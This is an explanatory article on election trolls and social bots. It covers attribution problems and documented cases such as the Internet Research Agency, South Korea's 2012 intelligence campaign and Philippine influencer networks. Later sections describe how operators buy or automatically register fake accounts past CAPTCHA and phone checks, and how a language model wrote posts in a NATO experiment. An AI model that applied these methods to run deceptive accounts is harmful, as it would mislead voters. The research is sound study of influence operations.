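# Trolls and social bots in election debates: documented cases, attribution and influence

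## What trolls and social bots are, and what a claim of election influence has to show

State-linked trolls are people whom a government or its contractor pays or directs to post on social media under false identities. Social bots are social media accounts run wholly or partly by software. Governments, parties and hired firms have used both to join arguments about elections, usually within an influence operation, meaning an organised effort to sway public debate while hiding who is behind it. Researchers documented automated political accounts in American campaigns as early as 2010. After the 2016 US presidential election, legislatures and newspapers took up the subject, academic research on it grew quickly, and some people claimed that such accounts can decide who wins. Others dispute that claim, partly because people use the terms "troll" and "bot" differently.

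### The vocabulary

One example of a social bot is an account with a script that automatically reposts every message carrying a candidate's hashtag. Many bots are openly automated. *The Rise of Social Bots* (Ferrara, Varol and colleagues, 2015) counts simple news feeds and automatic customer-service replies among the benign bots.

In everyday speech, a troll is someone who provokes strangers online for fun. Researchers who study elections use the word more narrowly, for someone paid to argue about an election while posing as an invented voter. Staff of the Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg did this around the 2016 American election, and South Korean intelligence officers did it at home in 2012. A sockpuppet is any false persona run by someone who hides who they are, whether or not a state is involved. For example, a candidate's brother creates one if he opens an account as a retired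 nurse to praise the candidate.

Researchers often call partly automated accounts cyborgs. During the 2017 British general election, some users let software post political messages from their real profiles. Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018), in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, use this case to show how hard the category is to define. They also ask whether it includes a person who schedules posts with an ordinary tool, or a broadcaster whose account posts automatically under occasional human supervision. There is no agreed threshold for how much automation makes an account a cyborg.

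Two further terms describe what groups of accounts do. Astroturfing, named after a brand of artificial grass, makes an organised campaign look like spontaneous support from ordinary citizens. For example, a firm might pay fifty freelancers to complain about a mayor as if each were doing so unprompted. Coordinated behaviour means accounts acting together in ways that independent users rarely would, such as forty accounts posting the same sentence within a minute. It need not involve deceit, since party members who agree to post a slogan at eight o'clock would look much the same from outside.

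Journalists and researchers often blur the distinction between trolls and bots. Gorwa and Guilbeault report that Polish speakers tend to treat the two words as synonyms, that the British and American press used "Russian trolls" and "Russian bots" interchangeably, and that one academic experiment with "bots" used accounts that the experimenter ran by hand.

### Two meanings of "social bot"

Specialists mainly divide over whether to define social bots by intent or by mechanism. Ferrara and colleagues described a social bot as an algorithm that produces content and interacts with people while "trying to emulate and possibly alter their behavior". Their own example of a news feed fits this definition badly, since a feed is hardly meant to pass for a person. Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, count any fully or partly automated account,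 whatever its purpose. A literature review, *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), lists a definition that covers accounts an adversary owns or has hijacked. *Exploring social bots* (2024) notes that no definition covers every case and that it is hard to set the cut-off between automated and non-automated accounts.

The number of bots a study finds depends on how it defines a bot. Suppose 1,000 accounts post about a televised debate. Of these, 60 are openly automated news feeds, 100 belong to activists and newsrooms that schedule some of their posts, and 40 are scripted accounts with invented names. A researcher who counts any account that uses automation finds 200 bots, or 20 per cent. A colleague who counts only deceptive accounts finds 40, or 4 per cent. Both counts are correct under their own definitions. A detector that picks out exactly those 200 accounts would make no errors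 by the first definition, but by the second, 160 of its 200 hits would be false positives, meaning accounts wrongly labelled as bots.

Florian Gallwitz and Michael Kreil tested Botometer, a widely used bot detector, in 2022 and concluded that the whole field was fundamentally flawed. Cresci and colleagues replied that the pair had labelled as human some accounts that automatically post agency headlines and others that cross-post through apps, whereas many detectors count any partly automated account as a bot. Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, who contributed to the reply, helped develop Botometer, so they are hardly neutral. Their point about mismatched definitions still stands, but Botometer's accuracy is a separate question and remains contested.

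Findings about behaviour can shift in the same way. Whether bots turn out to spread more false stories than people do will depend on whether the bots in the sample include hundreds of accurate news feeds. Cresci and colleagues note that some studies find bots play a prominent part in spreading problematic content, while others conclude the opposite. Differences in platform, topic and method must account for some of this disagreement, but nobody can compare the studies properly without first checking which accounts each one counted as bots.

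Loose definitions also cause harm outside universities. Gorwa and Guilbeault trace the popular statistic that bots generate more than half of all web traffic to counts made up largely of search-engine crawlers and similar programs, which don't interact with people. More seriously, a government can use a loose definition to justify silencing its critics. Gorwa and Guilbeault describe the Vietnamese government pressing Facebook to remove "false accounts" that had expressed anti-government views.

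Cresci and colleagues recommend defining bots by objective features such as automation, because an observer can look for those without guessing at motives. From here on, "social bot" has that broad sense unless a study uses the narrower one. Showing that an account is a bot therefore does not show that it is false.

### The five links

A claim that trolls or bots influenced an election contains five separate claims:

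1. The accounts are false: the people they present do not exist, or do not run them.
2. The accounts act together.
3. A named sponsor runs them or pays for them.
4. Voters see what they post.
5. Opinions, votes or public debate change as a result.

A claim of election influence has several parts, and different people hold the evidence for each. Anyone can inspect public profiles and posting times for signs that accounts are false or coordinated. Attribution, which means establishing who operates or pays for the accounts, usually requires login addresses, sign-in emails or payment records, and Gorwa and Guilbeault point out that academics do not have these. Platforms have records of what they showed to whom. Those records are not enough to establish an effect on voters, which also requires an estimate of what the same voters would have thought or done if the accounts had never existed.

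Uncertainty also accumulates along the chain. An investigator who has good grounds for every step, and is 80 per cent sure of each of the five links given the ones before it, should be only about 33 per cent sure that all five hold (0.8⁵), so the conclusion is more likely to be wrong than right.

In a Russian case, strong evidence of coordination did not identify a sponsor. On 5 and 6 December 2011, after a disputed parliamentary election, 25,860 fraudulent Twitter accounts posted 440,793 messages under the hashtags Russians were using to discuss the result and the protests. Thomas, Grier and Paxson, in *Adapting Social Spam Infrastructure for Political Censorship*, had registration and login data that outsiders normally lack. Almost all the accounts had email addresses from one provider, mail.ru. They fell into a few naming patterns and mostly followed one another, which persuaded the researchers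 that a single party controlled them. Some of the messages jeered at the opposition, and as early as May of that year thousands of the accounts had mocked a well-known anti-corruption blogger.

Thomas and colleagues named no sponsor and called the attacker unknown. Russia accounted for 1 per cent of the fraudulent accounts' logins, against 56 per cent for genuine users in the same conversations. Of the machines involved, 39 per cent were on blacklists, which suggests that the operators were working through other people's hacked computers. The accounts had probably come from a bulk seller that would serve any customer. The political slant of the messages suggests who benefited but does not show who paid. Twitter's relevance-ranked search results contained on average 53 per cent fewer of the bots' messages, so the number of messages sent is a poor guide to how many of them people saw when searching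 for election news.

In another case, the sponsor is better documented than the influence. In July 2020 Facebook removed a network of accounts and pages that it attributed to the American political operative Roger Stone and his associates. Graphika (2020), a social network analysis firm, found that most of the pages had fewer than 5,000 followers and that most of the posts drew no engagement from other users. Stone's own accounts were the exception, with about 60,000 followers each on Facebook and Instagram, but those followers knew whose posts they were reading.

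Reach does not establish persuasion either, because people may scroll past posts, disbelieve them, or already agree with them. Failing to prove an effect does not prove there was none, and a changed vote is only one kind of effect. The political scientist Dave Karpf has argued that disinformation can harm a democracy without swaying many votes, because it also weakens the norms that elections depend on. That is a broader claim about public life, and it needs its own evidence.

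### The American races of 2010

The first well-documented case came from the January 2010 special election in Massachusetts to fill Ted Kennedy's seat in the US Senate. Panagiotis Takis Metaxas and Eni Mustafaraj, computer scientists at Wellesley College, happened to be collecting every tweet that named either main candidate, the Democrat Martha Coakley or the Republican Scott Brown. They reported their findings in *From Obscurity to Prominence in Minutes* (Metaxas and Mustafaraj, 2010) and revisited the case in *The Fake News Spreading Plague* (Mustafaraj and Metaxas, 2017).

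On 15 January somebody created nine Twitter accounts within 15 minutes, with names such as "CoakleyCatholic". Over 138 minutes the accounts sent 929 tweets to 573 users. Every tweet linked to a website, registered the same day, that used clips of a Coakley speech out of context to suggest that she opposed the employment of Catholics in emergency rooms. New accounts have no followers to read their tweets, so the operators replied directly to people who were already discussing the race. Of the recipients, 96 per cent had tweeted about it in the four hours before the replies began, and 143, about a quarter, passed the link on. Twitter soon suspended all nine accounts.

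The case has become a standard example of what a handful of accounts can do. The evidence that the accounts were false and worked together is about as good as such evidence gets. The 2017 retelling names no sponsor and refers only to anonymous accounts. Mustafaraj and Metaxas estimated an audience of 61,732 from the followers of the people who retweeted. This figure measures potential exposure, meaning that the message appeared among posts from accounts a user follows, whether or not the user saw it. It also includes followers who had no vote in Massachusetts. Not every retweet was an endorsement. The journalist John Carney passed one on with the link removed and the comment "Wow! Political Tweetbots!"

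The messages could also reach voters through search engines. Google had begun to show fresh tweets near the top of its results only a month earlier, so accounts that kept repeating a message could put it in front of people who had never used Twitter. This exposure worried Metaxas and Mustafaraj most in 2010, and the figure of 61,732 does not include it. Brown overtook Coakley in the last days of the campaign, but Science News later judged it impossible to say whether the attack had influenced the outcome. The first people it reached were already arguing about the race, and many had probably made up their minds.

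That autumn a team at Indiana University looked for more. *Detecting and Tracking Political Abuse in Social Media* (Ratkiewicz, Conover and colleagues, 2011) describes the team's system, Truthy, which tracked how political phrases, links and hashtags spread through about 305 million tweets from the six weeks before the midterm elections. One user had posted the same messages from two accounts, more than 41,000 tweets in all, apparently to make a conservative hashtag seem to have more supporters. An anonymous account, @PeaceKaren_25, posted over 10,000 tweets in four months, nearly all supporting Republican candidates, and a companion account retweeted every one. For a time the pair's tweets appeared on the first page of Google results for "gopleader".

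In Delaware about ten bots sent thousands of tweets with links to articles attacking Chris Coons, the Democratic candidate for the Senate. The bots added varying hashtags and meaningless characters to the links so that Twitter would not notice the duplicates. They also mentioned the same few popular users at once, so that each target would think several people were sharing the news independently. Outsiders rarely manage to identify a sponsor, but Ratkiewicz and colleagues traced most of these accounts to a private citizen who ran the website carrying the articles.

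Few of the campaigns that Truthy detected spread far. Ratkiewicz and colleagues thought this might partly explain their classifier's accuracy of over 96 per cent, since failed campaigns spread in small, unusual patterns that software can easily recognise. Once a campaign catches on, they wrote, its pattern of spread becomes indistinguishable from a genuine one. If they are right, failed campaigns are overrepresented among those detected, and we can't infer from their small audiences how far undetected campaigns spread.

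### The surge of concern after 2016

For some years this remained a specialist subject. After the Brexit referendum and the election of Donald Trump, studies found bot activity around both votes. Congress summoned Facebook and Twitter to testify about foreign manipulation, and attention shifted from domestic deception, as in the Massachusetts and Delaware cases, to foreign governments, especially Russia's. By mid-2018, California legislators and Senator Dianne Feinstein had proposed that platforms label every bot account. Such labels would have missed much of what had alarmed them, because they would not have covered paid employees posting as invented Americans.

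Researchers began to count operations as well as accounts. A review by the Social Science Research Council, an American research body, cites a database that Diego Martin and Jacob Shapiro compiled from news reports. It lists 53 foreign influence efforts against 24 countries between 2013 and 2018, nearly 40 per cent of them aimed at the United States. These are attempts, and some had nothing to do with elections. The review found little to no solid evidence that Russian bots or trolls had meaningfully changed how Americans voted in 2016. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who made the best-known scholarly case that Russia tipped that election, accepted that nobody will ever know for sure how large the effect was. Yochai Benkler, Robert Faris and Hal Roberts instead emphasised years of change within America's own right-wing media.

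Cresci and colleagues observe that research on bots has dealt almost exclusively with finding them and describing their behaviour, with little work on measuring their impact.

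## How people run false accounts for governments and parties

Running many false accounts is office work in which managers hire writers, assign topics, count posts and report to whoever pays. These operations leave behind documents and former employees. The two state operations that outsiders have reconstructed in particular detail are the Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign in the United States and the South Korean intelligence service's 2012 domestic campaign.

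### A shift in St Petersburg

In 2015 the Internet Research Agency had an estimated 400 employees, who worked 12-hour shifts in nearly 40 rooms while managers watched them by closed-circuit television. These figures come from the journalist Adrian Chen. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* presents his reporting alongside leaked documents and newspaper interviews with former employees.

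Pay depended on skill. One employee earned about 45,000 rubles a month, roughly $700, while English-language writers could earn 65,000, roughly $1,000. Applicants to the Facebook department, where a former employee said the pay was double, had to pass a test of their English and their knowledge of American politics, and show that they were hostile to the United States. Managers penalised anyone who missed a quota or copied old posts.

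Ludmila Savchuk, who worked there, had to write five political posts, ten non-political posts and 150 to 200 comments on her colleagues' posts each shift. At least nine-tenths of her output therefore went into making other invented people look popular. According to documents that hackers leaked in 2014, each writer had to comment on news articles 50 times a day, run six Facebook accounts and ten Twitter accounts, and win 500 Facebook subscribers by the end of the first month. The two quotas probably applied to different departments.

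Employees began each shift by switching on a proxy service, which hid their computer's real internet address. They then received "technical tasks", each with a news item, some background and the conclusion their comments should reach. Between tasks they wrote as their characters. One former employee recalled posting about cakes and favourite music, with an occasional line calling the government in Kiev fascist.

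Impersonating Americans took more preparation. Staff read tens of thousands of comments by American users to learn how they argued about guns, taxes and gay rights. Managers forbade them to promote Russia or Vladimir Putin, on the grounds that Americans seldom talk about Russia. *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*, the U.S. Department of Justice's February 2018 indictment of the agency and its staff, describes day and night shifts that posted at hours suited to American time zones, and managers who circulated lists of American holidays. It also describes reviewers who checked whether posts sounded authentic, advised on the mix of text, pictures and video, and decided which account would publish a message and which would repeat it.

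The staff usually built an audience before posting political messages to it. A Facebook page called "Army of Jesus" had more than 216,000 followers when Facebook removed it, and nearly everything on it was devotional. In the last week of October 2016, its posts urged readers to walk with Jesus and count their blessings. On 1 November, a week before the election, the staff posted a claim that Hillary Clinton approved of removing God from the Pledge of Allegiance. The next day they went back to posting religious encouragement.

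The Internet Research Agency's aims are hard to infer from its posts because few of them mentioned the candidates. Only about 6 per cent of its tweets, 7 per cent of its Facebook posts and 18 per cent of its Instagram posts named Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump, so the election could look like a sideline. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence argued that the harmless posts built credibility for the few pointed ones. That is plausible for the agency's "Army of Jesus" page, but the same reasoning could treat any harmless post as evidence of a plot. Internal instructions are better evidence of intent. In February 2016 managers told staff to "use any opportunity to criticize Hillary" and to support Trump and Bernie Sanders. Later that year a reviewer rebuked the person running an anti-immigration group for criticising Clinton too rarely.

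### The American campaign

The agency registered as a company in July 2013 and had a department for the United States, the "translator project", by April 2014. A strategy paper from May 2014 set a goal for 2016 to "spread distrust towards the candidates and the political system in general", but did not name a preferred candidate. In June 2014 two employees toured nine states with cameras and disposable phones, after telling American visa officials that they were travelling for personal reasons. By July 2016 more than 80 people worked in the department.

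Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman with large Russian state catering contracts, paid for the work through his Concord companies. By September 2016 the monthly budget exceeded 73 million rubles, about $1.25 million. According to the indictment, this covered all of "Project Lakhta", which also addressed Russians at home and audiences in other countries. The American campaign must therefore have cost less, though people often quote the full sum as its price. Concord recorded the payments as software support and spread them over about fourteen bank accounts.

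Special counsel Robert Mueller, who investigated Russian interference in the election for the U.S. Department of Justice, reported the platforms' own counts of the accounts. Facebook had identified 470 Facebook accounts, which made 80,000 posts between January 2015 and August 2017, and 170 Instagram accounts. Twitter had identified 3,814 accounts, which posted 175,993 tweets in the ten weeks before the vote. Twitter judged about 15,000 of those tweets (8.4 per cent) to be about the election. The counts are minimums, since they include only the accounts that the companies found.

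At first the staff ran accounts for invented individuals. From early 2015 they increasingly ran accounts for invented organisations, which can attract followers who have no interest in any one person.

| Account | Posed as | Followers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Muslims of America (Facebook) | Muslim community group | over 300,000 | Mueller |
| Don't Shoot Us (Facebook) | Black social justice group | over 250,000 | Mueller |
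| Being Patriotic (Facebook) | Conservative group | over 200,000 | Mueller |
| Secured Borders (Facebook) | Anti-immigration group | over 130,000 | Mueller |
| @TEN_GOP (Twitter) | Tennessee Republicans | over 100,000 | Indictment |
| @jenn_abrams (Twitter) | Trump supporter in Virginia | 70,000 | Mueller |

The Internet Research Agency's conservative personas attacked Clinton and urged followers to vote for Trump. Its left-wing personas also attacked Clinton, but told followers to stay at home or choose someone else. In October 2016 the agency's Instagram account "Woke Blacks" argued that Black Americans would be better off not voting, and in November the agency paid to promote a "Blacktivist" post recommending Jill Stein, the Green Party candidate. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the agency targeted no group more than African Americans. Young Mie Kim, who studies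 digital advertising at the University of Wisconsin, found no comparable effort to keep conservatives from voting.

Advertising attracted most of the early press attention, but it was a small part of the agency's work. The agency spent about $100,000 on ads over two years. Its staff put far more labour into free posts and into getting real Americans to act for them.

Staff at Russia's Internet Research Agency organised dozens of US street rallies from abroad, using the same method. They used an invented persona to announce the event, message followers and recruit a volunteer to run it on the day, claiming that the persona was out of town. They then alerted local reporters, referred them to the volunteer, and posted pictures afterwards. Mueller found that some rallies drew hundreds of people and others few or none.

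The Florida rallies of 20 August 2016 are the best documented of those organised by Russia's Internet Research Agency. Facebook advertisements for them reached over 59,000 users in the state, and more than 8,300 clicked. The agency's staff paid one American to build a cage on a flatbed truck and another to dress as Clinton in a prison uniform. Trump's own Facebook page posted about the Miami rally. Some Trump campaign volunteers agreed to supply signs for the agency's rallies, but Special Counsel Robert Mueller found no evidence that any campaign official knew the requests came from foreigners.

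Other events appeared to support the candidate they were meant to hurt. In July 2016 "United Muslims of America" promoted a rally in Washington called "Support Hillary. Save American Muslims", and its operators recruited an American to hold a placard with a quotation in which Clinton appeared to praise Sharia law. On 12 November, after the election, one of the agency's groups held a rally in New York supporting Trump and another held one there opposing him.

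To pass as Americans, the operators connected through servers they rented in the United States, and used the social security numbers and birth dates of real people to open PayPal accounts and make false driving licences. They could also be careless. In May 2016, three days before Prigozhin turned 55, they persuaded an American to stand in front of the White House with a sign wishing a happy 55th birthday to "Dear Boss", and explained that the boss was their funder.

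### What became of the criminal case

On 16 February 2018 a grand jury charged thirteen Russians, the agency and two Concord companies, chiefly with conspiracy to defraud the United States. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) reported that none of the accused was in custody and that Russia does not extradite its citizens. The thirteen never appeared in court, but Concord Management and Consulting hired American lawyers and contested the charges. In March 2020, shortly before the trial, the Justice Department dropped the case against both Concord companies. It argued that Concord was using the proceedings to obtain sensitive information while Prigozhin stayed beyond the court's reach.

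No jury has heard this evidence, but much of it is credible without a verdict because the platforms' account lists, the leaked quotas and the former employees' stories came from separate sources and agree. One of the accused, Irina Kaverzina, wrote to a relative in September 2017 that "the FBI busted our activity" and that she was busy covering tracks. Prigozhin denied any connection for years, then declared in February 2023 that he had founded the agency and long managed it. He died in a plane crash that August.

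The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that the Kremlin had tasked and supported the operation, and called Putin's denial false. This link to the Russian state is harder for outsiders to check than the payments from Concord, because officials blacked out much of the surrounding text before publication, while prosecutors described the payments openly and in detail.

### South Korea's intelligence service, 2012

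On 11 December 2012, eight days before South Korea's presidential election, an opposition legislator tracked an officer of the National Intelligence Service to a private office. The officer locked herself in for more than 40 hours and deleted over 180 files. Prosecutors still recovered emails containing account names, passwords, instructions and the names or initials of the officers in charge of each account. The service had been supporting Park Geun-hye, the conservative candidate, who won with 51.6 per cent of the vote to Moon Jae-in's 48 per cent.

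The court published 1,008 of the account names, which belonged to 716 separate Twitter accounts. Keller, Schoch and colleagues (2019), in *Political Astroturfing on Twitter*, looked them up in a 10 per cent sample of tweets from June to December 2012 and found 702 active accounts with about 195,000 tweets. Researchers rarely have a list like this, which does not rely on how the accounts behaved online. The list is incomplete, because prosecutors suspected another 400 accounts that the judge refused to admit as evidence.

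According to the court record, the officers met daily to receive their topics, then worked from internet cafés to hide their location. Their accounts tweeted mainly in office hours and went quiet at weekends, when other South Koreans were most active. The accounts nearly stopped tweeting after the discovery on 11 December. Their messages promoted the governing party's ideas, disparaged liberal politicians and repeatedly brought up North Korea. The officers also aimed to pollute discussion on platforms where liberals were dominant.

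The officers' personas were unconvincing. Officers opened twenty or more accounts at a time, and nearly half of the tweets in the sample were retweets, often of a colleague. About 45,000 of the roughly 100,000 original tweets appeared on more than one account, and more than half of those duplicates went out in the same second.

Keller and colleagues explain this with principal-agent theory, which deals with employers who cannot watch everything their employees do. A supervisor can count tweets quickly but needs hours to judge whether fifty invented citizens are convincing, so employees produce the number and neglect the quality. Officers in Seoul reported their tweets, new followers and retweets of right-wing opinion leaders to a chief, and nobody seems to have rewarded them for believable characters. Managers in St Petersburg valued statistics just as much, but they also paid people to read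 the posts and criticise them. This may be why the St Petersburg operation produced Jenn Abrams, while the Seoul operation produced hundreds of near-copies that researchers could later use to find further suspects.

The courts also had to decide whether orders from the top had produced the posts. Judges at first acquitted the service's former director, Won Sei-hoon, of breaking election law. In July 2015 the Supreme Court ordered a new trial because it saw no explicit link between his directive and the hundreds of Twitter accounts, according to Snopes (2017). In August 2017 the service confirmed that it had tried to sway the vote. The Supreme Court finally upheld a four-year sentence, with 11 of the 13 justices accepting that Won had instructed his officers to post for one candidate and against others, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lesson from the ruling*.

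The military's Cyber Command also posted comments around the parliamentary and presidential elections of 2012. The Supreme Court upheld a two-year sentence for Yeon Je-wook, one of its former heads, over comments posted by his staff, The Asia Business Daily reported. Private groups may since have taken up the practice. The newspaper's *Presidential Election Comment Manipulation* (2025) reported that police referred the head of a conservative group to prosecutors in November 2025 over an accusation of running online comments before that year's presidential election.

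### Posting for hire in the Philippines

Ong and Cabañes (2018) conclude in *Architects of Networked Disinformation* that the typical organiser of false accounts in the Philippines works in advertising. They interviewed people who did the work and observed them online. According to Coconuts' *STUDY*, the interviewees were six executives, five anonymous influencers and nine operators of fake accounts.

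The executives at the top design a campaign for a politician much as they would for a soft drink, then hire influencers. Some influencers are known by name, while others run anonymous pages that usually share jokes or inspirational quotations. Like "Army of Jesus", these pages have already gathered followers who came for something other than politics. The influencers try to push a topic into Twitter's trending list and from there into the news. The account operators at the bottom follow scripts, liking and commenting on posts to make them seem popular.

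Hardly anyone in this chain is employed as a troll, as people were in St Petersburg. Rappler, a Philippine news site, described influencers who take on campaigns part-time and by the project, alongside jobs in IT, corporate marketing or managing celebrities' fan clubs. Lower-level workers did it mainly for money, while many executives wanted prestige as pioneers of a new industry. The arrangement benefits politicians by placing an agency between them and the accounts.

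Agencies are only one of four arrangements that Ong and Cabañes describe in a later report. In the in-house version, a politician's chief of staff expects the regular office staff to run false accounts on top of their duties, without extra pay. Another uses advertising and public relations firms, and a third uses "clickbait" businesses. Ong and Cabañes had observed these three themselves, but not the fourth, state-sponsored trolling.

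Interviews of this kind can show how people find the work and justify it to themselves, but not how much of it goes on, and people who sell influence have a reason to exaggerate their importance. Gaw et al. (2025) tried to measure it for the 2022 Philippine elections. They identified 1,425 influencer accounts on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and TikTok that campaigned covertly, and estimated the cost at $10.9 million if candidates paid retainers or $27 million if they paid per post. The two estimates differ only because of the assumed form of payment, and nobody has produced invoices to confirm either. Many influencers post as themselves and conceal only the client. This is still astroturfing, but removing false accounts would not stop it.

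In May 2026 the Philippines' National Bureau of Investigation asked Congress for a clear legal basis to pursue troll farms, as Escosio (2026) reported in *NBI seeks law vs troll farms, AI deepfakes*. In early June the House of Representatives passed a bill against coordinated troll farms, bot networks and sellers of fake accounts, according to Newsbytes.PH's *House passes bill targeting troll farms, fake accounts* (2026). The lack of such a law helps explain why the Philippine evidence consists of interviews and estimates rather than court verdicts like those in South Korea.

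Two episodes from 2026 show how hard enforcement would be. Antipov (2026), in *Обвинения в коммунизме против лозунгов за вице-президента*, reported that DFRLab, an American research group, had found two independent operations on the same Facebook pages, one spreading accusations of communism and the other posting slogans for the vice-president. Anyone who treated all the suspicious comments on those pages as one campaign would have blamed a single sponsor for the work of two. In December, the Philippine National Police denied running a troll farm after a post about an alleged internal directive spread online. They told Radyo Pilipinas, in *PNP, itinangging may troll farm* (2026), that officers who like and share official posts are merely passing on information. If the officers use their own names, they are not trolls in the sense used here, although the posts will still look more popular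 than they are.

### Turkey, Brazil and Russia at home

For several other countries, the best evidence comes from the platforms' own disclosures. In June 2020 Twitter removed 7,340 accounts that it attributed to the youth wing of Turkey's governing AK Party. The operators used false personas and hijacked accounts to praise President Erdoğan and attack his opponents. The following month Facebook announced the removal of a Brazilian network that it linked to employees in the offices of President Jair Bolsonaro and two of his sons, both legislators. This resembles the in-house arrangement in the Philippines.

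The companies keep private most of the login records behind these attributions, and no court has tested their conclusions. A list of accounts also cannot show who ordered the activity. A party's youth wing, for example, may act on instructions or on its own initiative.

The Internet Research Agency, which ran the best-known troll operation aimed at foreign audiences, also targeted Russians. Its staff filled Russian forums and news comments with praise for Putin, and according to Mueller the wider project included media outlets for Russian audiences, such as the "Federal News Agency". Evidence about this domestic operation comes mainly from leaks and former employees, with some from prosecutors.

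### Are domestic operations more common?

The cases suggest that influence operations are mostly domestic, but they are a poor sample, and the inventories were not designed to settle the question. Martin and Shapiro's database, for example, contains only foreign efforts, so a reader who relied on it alone would think that influence operations were mostly international.

*The Global Disinformation Order*, a 2019 inventory by Samantha Bradshaw and Philip Howard of the Oxford Internet Institute, found organised manipulation of social media in 70 countries. In each of them, at least one party or government agency was trying to shape opinion at home. Facebook and Twitter had attributed foreign operations to only seven countries. The two figures are not directly comparable. The 70 comes from a search of news reports and other publications and includes any organised effort, even one that uses some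 real accounts, while the seven includes only countries that the two companies' investigators held responsible. Both figures count countries, so a government that runs thirty foreign campaigns counts the same as a government that runs one.

Detection is also uneven, and probably misses more domestic operations than foreign ones. A foreign operator may log in from the wrong country, post at the wrong hours or write slightly wrong English. A local party worker makes none of these mistakes, and may work for the government that would have to investigate. South Korea's operation was exposed because a legislator found where it was being run, and the Philippine industry because some of its members agreed to talk. American newspapers and platforms searched hard for Russian operations after 2016, which must have raised the number of foreign operations found.

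More governments and parties probably run false accounts against their own citizens than against foreigners. Every governing party faces rivals at home at every election, and its staff already know the country's language and quarrels, whereas the Internet Research Agency sent two people across nine US states to study American politics. Nobody has the data to say whether domestic or foreign campaigns produce more posts or reach more voters.

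## How bot networks amplify election posts

Bot networks make other people's election posts look popular. Ludmila Savchuk's main task in St Petersburg was to do this for her colleagues' posts, but a bot network needs far less labour. Its accounts add likes, reposts and views to posts and followers to the people who wrote them, sometimes real politicians who are unaware of it. The accounts themselves write little that could persuade a voter. Operators hope that the platform's ranking software will show the boosted posts to real people, who will then think many others agree with the posts.

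### Where the accounts come from

Opening an account typically requires an email address and a phone number that can receive a code, and may require solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out. Businesses sell ways around all of these checks. In autumn 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts linked such services into a program that registered accounts automatically, as described in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026), a study for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence. The program worked on TikTok and YouTube, which asked for no CAPTCHA, and on X and Instagram, where a paid service solved it. Facebook and Bluesky suspended the new accounts at once. The team could not automate registration on VKontakte, a Russian network that accepts new users only through its phone app.

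Many operators buy ready-made accounts instead of registering their own. In 2025, an Instagram or X account cost about one euro cent on average, a Facebook, TikTok or YouTube account 7 to 9 cents, and a VKontakte account about 70 cents. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues treat a high price partly as a sign that a platform makes registration difficult. The price does not show how long an account will last, since X accounts were among the cheapest and X later removed most of those in the experiment.

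Older accounts look more genuine because they have a history. Operators can hijack them, as in the Turkish case, or give old fake accounts new identities. Many of the accounts active around the Dutch election of 2025 had previously posed as American supporters of Donald Trump.

Operators use software because one person cannot run hundreds of accounts by hand. *Dutch intelligence services help the US to disturb Russian interference* (NL Times, July 2024) reported on a network of just under a thousand fake profiles. The Dutch services thought it "very likely" that the Russian government had helped develop the software that created them. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues built their own system from commercial products. They put instructions for each post in a spreadsheet, a language model wrote the text, other programs made the pictures, and a scheduling service published everything and logged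 the results. Automating likes and reposts is simpler because they require no text.

### From false likes to real feeds

Platforms earn money from advertising and want people to stay, so their ranking software favours posts that hold attention or draw reactions. Rathenau Instituut's *Scrollend naar de stembus* (2026), a Dutch study commissioned by a parliamentary committee, compares this software to a megaphone that amplifies some voices and not others.

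If 300 false accounts repost a candidate's message within five minutes, the platform's software may treat the burst as a sign of interest and show the post to several thousand people who do not follow the candidate. Genuine reactions from some of those people can then spread it further without the false accounts. Reposting a hashtag can also push it into a platform's list of trending topics. False followers have a slower effect. They make an obscure account look established, and X also uses data on who follows whom when it recommends posts.

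The weak point in this account is the claim that false reactions lead to wider distribution. Outsiders can see the reposts but not how the ranking software weighed them, and a platform can discount reactions from accounts it distrusts. Twitter's ranked search already left out many of the Russian bots' messages in 2011. Large numbers can also influence people directly, if they take a post with 5,000 likes more seriously than one with five.

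### What the NATO centre bought

The Riga centre has run its experiment since 2019. Between September and November 2025, it published 126 non-political posts from 28 false accounts on seven platforms, then ordered engagement from ten sellers. It received 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares, and traced them to 30,011 accounts.

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues say that this cost €252, but they give the same figure for a separate test with advertisements. The two parts of that test cost €130 and €121, which add up to almost exactly €252, so the cost of the ordinary engagement is unclear. The ten cryptocurrency payments to the sellers came to about $230, which suggests that the ordinary engagement cost a similar amount.

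A standard basket of likes, comments, views and followers cost the most on X and the least on Bluesky, though views alone were cheap on X, at 156,000 for €10. Sellers delivered about 76.5 per cent of orders within 72 hours, down from 96 per cent in 2024. The team interprets slow delivery as a sign that platforms are obstructing the sellers.

| Platform | False accounts removed after five weeks | Bought engagement still online after four weeks |
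|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% |

(Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give both figures for TikTok.)

The platforms removed an average of 50.4 per cent of the accounts, up from 13 per cent in 2024. This average weights each platform equally, and individual rates ranged from 4 to 96 per cent. Removing an account does not always remove the engagement it generated. Bluesky deleted more than half of the accounts but none of the engagement, and VKontakte deleted nearly all of the accounts but left 70 per cent of the engagement.

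In an election, how quickly platforms remove fake engagement matters as much as how much they eventually remove. A campaign that bought fake engagement in its last week would receive most of it before polling day, and a clean-up a month later would come too late. The published figures do not show how much the platforms had removed after three days.

User reports led to few removals. Five weeks after the purchase, the team reported a sample of the false accounts. Facebook removed the largest share, nearly a quarter, while X removed 2.5 per cent and VKontakte 2 per cent. These accounts had already survived the platforms' own checks, so they were probably the harder ones to catch.

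In the advertising test, the team bought fake accounts that were ready to place ads. Ads don't need bots for distribution because the platform itself shows them to users. For €130, the ads drew 206,234 views and 200 likes. The team then ordered comments on the ads. Those on Instagram received more than three times the number ordered, those on Facebook under 1 per cent and those on TikTok none.

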